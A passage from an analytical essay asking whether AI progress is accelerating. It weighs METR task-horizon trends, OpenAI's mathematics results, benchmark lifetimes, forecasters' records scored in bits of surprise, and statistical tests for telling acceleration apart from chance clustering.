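| Manuscripts | 722 | 2 hours |

Every row in the table describes the same release, yet the longest gap is more than 700 times the shortest. Errors in the proofs make far less difference. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and removing the three lowers the count by less than 1%.

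Even these averages are artificial, because all 722 manuscripts appeared at once after a gap of 66 days. The dates reflect OpenAI's publishing schedule more than its model's speed. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. A company can also run thousands of attempts at the same time. OpenAI could have published the same results one family a day for a year, which would have made the gaps 24 hours.

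The number of results also depends on how many problems a company tries. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was about 9%, whereas Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier announcement. The success rate fell as the number of results grew, presumably because the company had moved on to a different mix of problems. The August release contained ten results, each costing less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many times it had spent $2,000 without finding a solution.

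Between August and October, OpenAI went from ten results in one release to 372 families in another, so the gaps between results shrank enormously. The gap between announcements was about 38 days before the Navier–Stokes solution and 28 days after it, but two intervals are too few to show a trend.

### Task horizons

METR's task horizon gives a longer series on AI systems themselves. The figures here are the lengths of tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. The gap is the horizon's doubling time, which doesn't depend on what anyone considers a breakthrough.

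| Period | Tests | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average from 2019 | Original | About 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | Original | About 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | Original | About 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| 2023 to January 2026 | Revised | About 131 days | 6.9-fold |

In 2025, the doubling time on the original tests was about a third shorter than the long-run average. But the 2025 figure is based on few models, and one jump could explain it. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was well above the earlier trend, and progress in the next few months was closer to the old pace.

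The last row is not directly comparable with the others because METR changed the tests in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The revision alone made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, and METR (2026) acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Counting only models since 2024 shortens the doubling time again, to the roughly three months that Chan and colleagues use. That is less than half the original 210 days, but part of the difference comes from the new tests and the choice of starting year.

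Some doublings of task length may also be harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

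The best models passed through the easy range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so the horizon may have grown faster in those years than the models' underlying ability did. By 2025 they had left that range, and doublings of the horizon became harder but took less time. This strengthens the case that something really sped up in 2025.

Errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as exact, even if only a few people tried the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and for failed attempts. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For example, if every task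 took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would be twice as long and the doubling time would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. Those people would have worked faster, making the hard tasks seem shorter than they should. This would lower the measured horizons of the newest models in particular, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

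### Can the test still measure the newest models?

A bigger problem for 2026 is that the best models can do nearly everything in the test. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described the tests as nearly saturated, about five weeks after METR published the revised set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

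Going from 5 hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling every two months. But the interval around the 12-hour estimate is consistent with anything from a doubling every 20 days to one about every two and a half years. Including the uncertainty about Opus 4.5 would widen that range, so one such pair of models can't show whether doublings were getting faster.

The uncertainty is largest for long tasks because METR had few of them and often had to guess how long people would need. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Hiring experts to spend days or weeks on a task, several times over, is expensive, and METR needs more of these tasks as the horizon lengthens.

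METR extended the tests on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which depend on judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

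The same update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which suggests a fast but steady pace. The horizon data indicate that the gaps shortened around 2024 and 2025, from six or seven months to four or perhaps three, but don't clearly show further shortening in 2026. The data also concern tasks with checkable answers, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work found much slower growth in that work.

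### A run of separate breakthroughs

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data are equally consistent with an exponential trend and with a few separate breakthroughs that each grow quickly and then level off. Their analysis covers 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025.

Ge and colleagues first fitted a single S-curve to all the horizons. An S-curve's growth speeds up until its inflection point, then slows down. METR had placed that point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

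Their second model treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies, a base language model and reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(t)\big)$$

Here $b(t)$ and $r(t)$ are separate S-curves for the base and for reasoning at release date $t$, and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their scale. (This $r$ is unrelated to the returns ratio.) For models without reasoning, the second factor is 1. The fitted base curve passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The reasoning curve was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

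When two growing quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a second technology can shorten the doubling time even if neither technology is accelerating. Suppose the base technology alone doubles the horizon every 210 days. Adding a second technology that doubles it every 378 days would cut the combined doubling time to 135 days, the figure for 2025. If the second technology then levelled off, the doubling time would return to 210 days, and if both levelled off, growth would stop. On this account, the gaps shrank because two technologies were improving at the same time, and they will widen unless another one starts to contribute.

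The paper's theorem is less helpful than this about gaps. It covers several S-curves that all grow from the start and level off one after another. Each time one levels off, the combined growth slows, so the doubling time only gets longer. In METR's data, the doubling time got shorter for a while. The model can match that only if one technology arrives late, as reasoning did in September 2024.

The single S-curve fits METR's horizons much better than METR's own exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. It measures error on the scale they used to fit their curve, which is the horizons themselves. On that scale, an error of ten minutes counts the same whether the horizon is five minutes or three hours, so the latest models dominate the result. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where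 an error of 10% counts the same at any length, and the exponential explains 98% of the variation on that scale. The two-technology model also has more adjustable parameters, and no one had tested either model on new data.

Newer data count against the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's original estimates for the best models of June 2025 were below two hours, so an inflection point at that date would put the ceiling below four hours. By the end of that year, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above that ceiling.

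The two-technology model has held up longer, since its forecast did not diverge from METR's until July 2026. In November, METR found continued exponential growth, which is evidence against a plateau, although the exact pace in between is hard to recover because the earlier tests had saturated. The general idea is nearly impossible to refute, because someone can always explain continued growth by adding a third S-curve. Ge and colleagues say they want to offer a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also consider plausible. The data can't show whether there will be another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

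### How long benchmarks last

AI researchers often say that models now master new benchmarks almost as soon as they are published. The ARC-AGI tests, puzzles that are fairly easy for people and have been hard for AI, allow a comparison across versions. In the first two, the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The third puts the solver in interactive environments without instructions.

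| Test | Launch | High score | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | March 2026 | 100%, November 2026 | 8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | 79%, November 2026 | 8 |

Scores on the third version depend a lot on the setup. At its launch, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored below 1%. In November, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

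ARC-AGI-3 lasted eight months if results from an adapted setup count, but without one, no model has yet come close to a perfect score. Even on the standard setup, the test will have lasted less time than ARC-AGI-2 if a model masters it before November 2027. That looks likely, because scores rose from below 1% to 79% in eight months. How long the first version lasted also depends on which results count. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the limit on computing power, and reached 87.5% only by using far more than the rules allowed.

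Starting scores also affect how long models take to reach a given level. The best model solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition problems, when researchers published it in March 2021, and models took 42 months to pass 90%. They took only 24 months to reach that level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, but they started at about 39%, so they had much less room to improve. The two later ARC tests are easier to compare because leading models began near zero on both.

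Comparing only the benchmarks that models have mastered would make lifetimes seem to shrink even if they hadn't. A list compiled in December 2026 can include a test from 2019 that lasted one year or six, but it can include a test from March 2026 only if that test lasted less than nine months. Longer-lasting tests from 2026 are missing because models haven't mastered them yet. In its study of conjectures, AI Impacts handled the same problem with a statistical method that includes the unsolved ones.

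The ARC series is less prone to this error because the table includes all three versions, whether or not a model has mastered them. It supports a large fall in lifetimes, from more than five years for the 2019 test to at most 20 months for the 2025 test. The further fall to eight months in 2026 holds only for the adapted setup.

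## Whether surprise measures progress or poor forecasts

Counts of solved problems and mastered tests don't show whether anyone expected the results. A surprise is the difference between an outcome and what someone expected, so surprises can come closer together because AI is progressing faster, because forecasts are getting worse, or because people are making more forecasts.

Forecasters can measure the size of a surprise in bits. If someone gave an event the probability $p$ and it happens, the surprise is

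$$-\log_2 p$$

A probability of 50% gives 1 bit, 10% gives 3.3 bits and 1% gives 6.6. Each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Even good forecasts produce surprises. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 20 events a year, on average two will happen, six months apart. With 200 events a year, the average gap falls to 18 days, even if the forecaster's accuracy and the pace of progress stay the same. Comparisons over time therefore have to account for the number of questions asked. AI researchers answered questions about 32 milestones in a 2016 survey, whereas a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute now answers new questions every month.

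If eight of the 20 events happened instead of two, the forecasts would look faulty. If the events were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see eight or more in only about one of every 2,400 such sets. But AI milestones are rarely independent. One new method can bring several at once, so eight surprises from one new model are closer to one surprise than to eight. For example, if all 20 events depended on the same discovery, someone could correctly give each a 10% chance, and all 20 would happen a tenth of the time.

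### Missing a steady trend

A forecaster can also miss every year while the growth rate stays constant. This happens if a quantity doubles each year and the forecaster always expects it to grow by the same amount as the year before.

| Year | Quantity | Forecast | Miss | Miss as a share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 25% |
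| 5 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 25% |

The quantity doubles each year, and every forecast misses by a quarter of the outcome. The misses therefore double each year too, so the forecaster may well feel that progress is speeding up even though the growth rate is constant.

The number of bits depends on the margin of error the forecaster allows. Suppose the forecaster expects errors to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 every year. The chance of an outcome at least as high as the actual one is then 16% in year 3, 2.3% in year 4 and 0.003% in year 5, so the surprise rises from 2.7 bits to 5.5 and then 15. If the standard deviation is instead a third of the forecast, the surprise stays at 2.7 bits every year.

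Longer forecasts have larger errors. In year 3 the quantity is 4 and has just grown by 2, so the forecaster expects it to reach 16 in six years, but it gets there in two.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to a similar mistake. He hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a test score doubling from 2% to 4% is as large a gain as one doubling from 10% to 20%. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) thinks the people with the best forecasting records on AI capabilities did well "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously", even when the results sounded like science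 fiction. The method has limits on a test like FrontierMath because a percentage can't keep doubling.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey, which 352 AI researchers answered. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Alexander graded their forecasts. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and Alexander found that nine milestones had come early and none late. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range.

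The comparison isn't a fair test of whether AI suddenly sped up, because every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so none of the milestones could have been overdue in 2023. Three of the nine had already happened by 2021. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the researchers expected that milestone in 2027. They had overlooked past progress, which isn't evidence of how fast AI moved afterwards. ChatGPT reached another five milestones three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years, so their forecasts were badly wrong, but a single release accounts for all five.

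Alexander suspects that many respondents give whatever delay sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of the year. The expected date of a typical milestone moved back by three years in the six years between the two surveys. Suppose someone always answers "six years" about a milestone that arrives in 2023. That answer is one year too early if given in 2016 and five years too late if given in 2022. This person will have a run of surprises whenever several milestones are close, even if AI has been approaching them at a constant speed.

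Researchers may update their forecasts all at once. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year before. That date had moved by only one year over the previous six years. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average in 2023, and 11 of them moved later.

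The wording of the survey question changed forecasts more than a year of news did. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for human-level machines 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The same event can therefore be a large surprise relative to one version of the survey and a small one relative to the other.

The wording of the questions doesn't explain why the forecasts about mathematics were wrong. In 2023, the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that another survey, in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, less than two years after that survey.

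Even here, the size of the surprise depends on the question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. By that forecast, the solution carried only 0.7 bits of surprise. But if the expert had spread the 60% evenly over 15 years, each year would have had a 4% chance, and a solution in the first year would carry 4.6 bits. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which puts the surprise at 3.8 bits, and he calls his estimate "woefully off".

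### The same results, different surprises

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and world events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with experts in AI and other fields for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that have since happened. Three are scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

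| Result | Experts | Bits | Superforecasters | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 2.2 | 9.3% | 3.4 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 2.0 | 7.2% | 3.8 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 1.2 | 20.1% | 2.3 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 3.5 | 2.3% | 5.4 |

The four results add up to about 9 bits of surprise for the experts and 15 for the superforecasters. AI progress was the same for both groups, so the 6-bit difference comes entirely from their forecasts.

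Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both greatly overestimated, for example, how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute cautions that such rules did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

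The institute's newer panel has also underestimated the pace of progress. At the end of 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the model had solved 5 problems out of 15. Each problem was therefore worth almost 7 percentage points, and the model reached the 2030 forecast about five years early by solving three more problems than the experts had expected for 2026.

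A forecast from spring 2026 shows the panel's error more clearly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the task horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

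Counting from 20 April, the panel's forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.5 by the end of December implies a doubling about every 209 days. That is almost exactly METR's average since 2019, but METR's more recent doubling time was about 131 days. If the horizon at 80% success grows as fast as the usual one at 50%, the recent trend gives 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6. Much of the panel's error therefore seems to come from following an old trend. Mythos was also ahead of the newer trend, which would not have reached Mythos's horizon until early September.

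Todd scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may have been too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet.

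He finds that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. That is up to three times as long as they predicted, a larger error than "a little" suggests. Anyone who believed the leaders would have been surprised several times by slow progress but seldom by fast progress.

421 forecasters surveyed by the AI Digest did better still on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its monthly newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

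| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

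The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, announced around the time of the survey, where the model had a score.

On FrontierMath, this group expected 40% by the end of 2025 and was right. Months later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The score at the end of 2025 was therefore a large surprise for Todd but not for this group.

Revenue was different, because even these bullish forecasters expected only about half the real figure. Some of the error came from an outdated starting value. But tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in a year. Many of the forecasters already assumed exponential growth, so a failure to think exponentially doesn't explain the miss. However, revenue can grow quickly because more people start paying for AI, so it is weak evidence about the pace of research.

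### Was AlphaGo a break in the trend?

People have argued over the same question since AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015 and the world-class player Lee Sedol in 2016. Press coverage often described the victory as a decade early. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier Go programs, had expected such a win to take about ten years.

Others had expected superhuman Go programs sooner. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about one year off. In 2015, the poker researcher Michael Bowling predicted it would take at most five. Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, so the famous ten-year estimate may have been just the most quotable one.

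The trend doesn't fully account for AlphaGo either. Go programs had been improving more slowly in the years before 2015, and anyone who repeated Yamashita's calculation then would have predicted a later date. AlphaGo was probably a real jump above the trend. But DeepMind had put far more money and computing power into Go than the small teams whose programs made up the trend. A forecast that took effort into account might have shown a much smaller jump, or none, but nobody was publishing one. The victory is therefore weak evidence about whether AI research as a whole had begun to move faster.

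Researchers now track more of these trends, including AI's skill at forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters on real events. In October 2025, extending the trend suggested that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026. The statistician Nate Silver had said it would take 10 to 15 years. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up. This was about a decade earlier than Silver's view implied, but only a few months ahead of the published trend.

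A separate tournament had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that professional forecasters scored higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, but the margin wasn't statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals did beat every individual system. De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, has changed his mind.

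### Shouldn't forecasters learn?

Surprises may still be evidence of acceleration, because forecasters can learn from their errors. In the doubling example, a forecaster who noticed the pattern of misses would soon expect doublings and stop being surprised. If forecasters correct themselves and keep missing in the same direction, the growth rate may be rising.

The history gives this argument some support. Forecasting errors used to go in both directions. A review of 64 AI questions in 2021, which Open Philanthropy (2023) cites, found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. When Alexander graded the 2016 survey, its errors were balanced. Since then, most panels have leaned heavily towards underestimating the pace. Forecasters' habits probably didn't change that much in a few years, so a change in the pace of AI is a natural explanation.

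But a single change of pace can cause a long run of misses. Suppose a quantity has been doubling once a year and then speeds up, and that after each year forecasters move their expected rate halfway to the rate they have just seen. Todd's early forecasts were similar, often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The table gives each year's miss in doublings.

| Year | One speed-up, to 2 doublings a year | Continuing acceleration, to 2, 3, 4 and 5 doublings a year | One speed-up, forecasters never adjust |
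|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.88 | 1 |

In all three columns, forecasters guess too low four years in a row. If progress speeds up once, the misses halve each year as the forecasters catch up. If it keeps accelerating, the misses grow, approaching two doublings. If the forecasters don't learn, the misses stay the same size. Counting surprises can't distinguish these cases, but measuring the misses can, provided one knows whether the forecasters are adjusting.

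The panel's members seem to have adjusted their views slowly. The institute asked them in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These answers concern AI's effect on society, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of its abilities. But the forecasts of the task horizon also lagged behind the recent trend.

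Todd's record fits a single speed-up better than continuing acceleration. He says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts became more accurate afterwards. But he also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration, and a handful of forecasts from one person is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

Acceleration doesn't have to surprise anyone, either. The scenario *AI 2027* assumed that progress would speed up, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, later revised to about 75%. The best evidence that progress has accelerated faster than forecasters have learned to expect comes from the same group. Their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one METR's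 assessment implied in November, which is at least 4.6 bits of surprise for people who were expecting acceleration. But this is a single result, based on one company and an estimate with a wide range.

### A record that could tell the difference

To separate acceleration from slow updating, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions at regular intervals. They would choose the questions in advance and keep those where AI progress falls short of the forecasts. Forecasters would give both probabilities and the growth rate they expect, so researchers could see whether the forecasters were adjusting. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a start, since 264 experts and superforecasters took part in both its first survey and the one in spring 2026.

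The researchers would compare the human forecasts with those from a fixed rule that extends the last two years' trend on a logarithmic scale. If the human forecasts are too low while the rule's are about right, people are updating too slowly. After a single speed-up, the rule's forecasts would also be too low, but only until its two years of data all came from the faster period. If they stayed too low for much longer than two years, on several unrelated measures, the growth rate would be rising. Researchers could run the rule on old data today, as long as they chose the measures and the two-year window before looking at the results.

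Such a record could show that progress had accelerated without showing that AI had caused it, since companies might have bought more chips. Conditional forecasts could help test whether AI was the cause. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027. If AI reaches that level and progress doesn't speed up, people who gave a high probability will have been wrong about the feedback loop, however many other AI results surprise them.

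## Whether a run of short gaps can be told from steady progress

If the gaps between AI breakthroughs have shrunk for reasons other than poor forecasts, a feedback loop could be the cause, but so could steady progress, growing effort or luck. A long enough list of dates can rule out some of these explanations if the reader knows what each date represents.

### Shorter gaps without a feedback loop

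Even steady exponential growth produces shrinking gaps if people count a breakthrough each time capability rises by a fixed amount. For a capability that starts at 1 and doubles every year, getting from level $k$ to level $k+1$ takes $\log_2(1+1/k)$ years, or roughly $1.44/k$. By level 100, a breakthrough comes about every five days, though the capability still takes a year to double.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. If breakthroughs are evenly spaced along that growth, about half of all breakthroughs so far fall within the last doubling. If each doubling takes a year, people could truthfully say in any year that the past 12 months had brought as many breakthroughs as all of earlier history.

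Following more fields also shortens the gaps. If ten independent fields each produce one breakthrough a year, the average gap between breakthroughs is 1.2 months. Someone who followed one field and now follows all ten would see the gap fall by 90%, although no field has sped up. Bauschard's six days in November combined number theory, complexity theory and art history. Comparing gaps within a single field avoids this problem, and in mathematics the gaps between solutions to famous problems did shrink.

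Companies can also shorten the gaps between record scores by releasing models more often. If a company's best model gains 12 points a year on some test, yearly releases would set one record a year and monthly releases would set twelve. Epoch AI guarded against this in its April analysis by drawing a line between successive records and comparing scores day by day.

More inputs, such as chips and staff, also shorten the gaps, and this effect multiplies with the effect of having more fields. If breakthroughs arrive in proportion to inputs, ten times as many fields with three times the inputs in each would cut a 12-month gap to about 12 days.

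### Clusters that arise by chance

Gaps vary even when the underlying process stays the same. In the simplest model of random events, a Poisson process, a breakthrough is equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one came. If the average gap is $m$, the chance that a gap lasts longer than $t$ is $e^{-t/m}$. With an average of 30 days, half of the gaps are shorter than 21 days and a fifth are shorter than a week, because a few very long gaps raise the average.

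Short gaps can also cluster by chance. If breakthroughs arrive at random, at an average of about 12 a year, the chance that at least two more follow a given one within seven days is about 2.3%. Three or more should therefore fall within a week roughly once every three and a half years. Successive gaps can also shrink in order by luck. All orders of three random gaps are equally likely, so each gap is shorter than the one before it in one case out of six. For four gaps, the chance is one in 24.

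People have long mistaken such clusters for patterns. During the flying-bomb attack on London in the Second World War, many said the bombs were landing in clusters. The actuary Clarke tested this in 1946 by dividing 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counting the hits in each. The table compares his counts with those expected if the 537 bombs had fallen at random.

| Hits in a square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
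|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares observed | 229 | 211 | 93 | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| Squares expected | 226.7 | 211.4 | 98.5 | 30.6 | 7.1 | 1.6 |

If the bombs had clustered, more squares would have had no hits, and more would have had several, than expected by chance. The probability theorist Feller used the example to show that randomness looks like clustering to the untrained eye.

Earthquakes are a closer parallel, because people worried that the rate itself had risen. Five earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 or more occurred in the years after 2004. *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased* (Shearer and Stark, 2012) examined the record of large earthquakes since 1900. The rate at magnitude 8 and above had been at a record high since about 2004, but it had been almost as high before, and the rate of smaller earthquakes was near its historical average. *Random variability explains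 apparent global clustering of large earthquakes* (2011) applied three kinds of statistical test and could not reject the hypothesis that large earthquakes occur at random at a constant average rate.

Shearer and Stark warn that most random sequences have some feature that looks improbable if people choose the feature after seeing the sequence. Essays about one extraordinary week in AI have this weakness, because the writer sees the news before choosing the week, its length and which events count.

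Both earthquake studies also treated aftershocks separately, because one large earthquake sets off many smaller ones. Similarly, when a new AI model solves dozens of problems in its first weeks, those solutions are closer to one event than to dozens. Even so, luck is not a plausible explanation for the burst of solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026, which in half a year reached eight times the previous record for a full year.

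Engineers have standard tests for whether events are becoming more frequent, because they need to know when a machine is wearing out. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes one called the Laplace test. If $n$ events occur at a constant rate over a period of length $T$, their average date should fall near the middle of the period. The test measures how far the average date, $\bar{t}$, lies from the middle:

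$$z = \frac{\bar{t} - T/2}{T/\sqrt{12n}}$$

If 12 breakthroughs came at a steady rate over 24 months, their expected average date would be month 12, with a standard deviation of two months. To count as evidence of acceleration, the average would have to fall after about month 15.3, a threshold that limits false alarms to 5%. If the rate were doubling every year, the average date would typically be month 14.7, so the test would miss the doubling about six times in ten. A dozen breakthroughs over two years are therefore too few to reliably detect even quite rapid acceleration.

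### How the test by Li and colleagues works

Li and colleagues designed a test for the kind of acceleration a feedback loop would produce. Their model turns the standard equation for the loop into a series of separate improvements. Each improvement arrives after a random wait and multiplies AI capability by the same factor, $1+h$, so $h = 0.01$ means a 1% improvement.

An observer has to choose between two accounts of these waits:

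- **Steady progress.** Improvements arrive at a constant average rate, $q_0$. Capability grows exponentially, because each improvement multiplies it by the same factor.
- **Accelerating progress.** Each improvement raises the arrival rate by the same percentage, so after $k$ improvements the rate is $q_0e^{k\ell}$. Here $\ell = (\lambda-\beta)\ln(1+h)$, which is positive when the returns ratio is above 1.

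The number $\ell$ is the acceleration per improvement. The observer records the first $n$ waits, $\tau_0$ to $\tau_{n-1}$, and then decides once. For each wait, the observer compares how likely it would be under the two accounts. Adding up the logarithms of these comparisons gives a score:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[k\ell-(e^{k\ell}-1)\,q_0\tau_k\right]$$

A high score favours acceleration and a low score favours steady progress. The first wait contributes nothing, because both accounts start at the same rate. Later waits count for more, so short ones keep the subtracted term small and raise the score.

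Li and colleagues ask how many waits the observer needs to keep both kinds of error, false alarms and missed accelerations, at or below 5%. When $\ell$ is small, the answer is approximately

$$n \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3} \approx 3.19\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

where $z = 1.645$ is the standard normal value for a 5% error. They call this the cube-root law. In words, the number of observations grows as the cube root of $1/\ell^2$, so if each improvement speeds progress up by only an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

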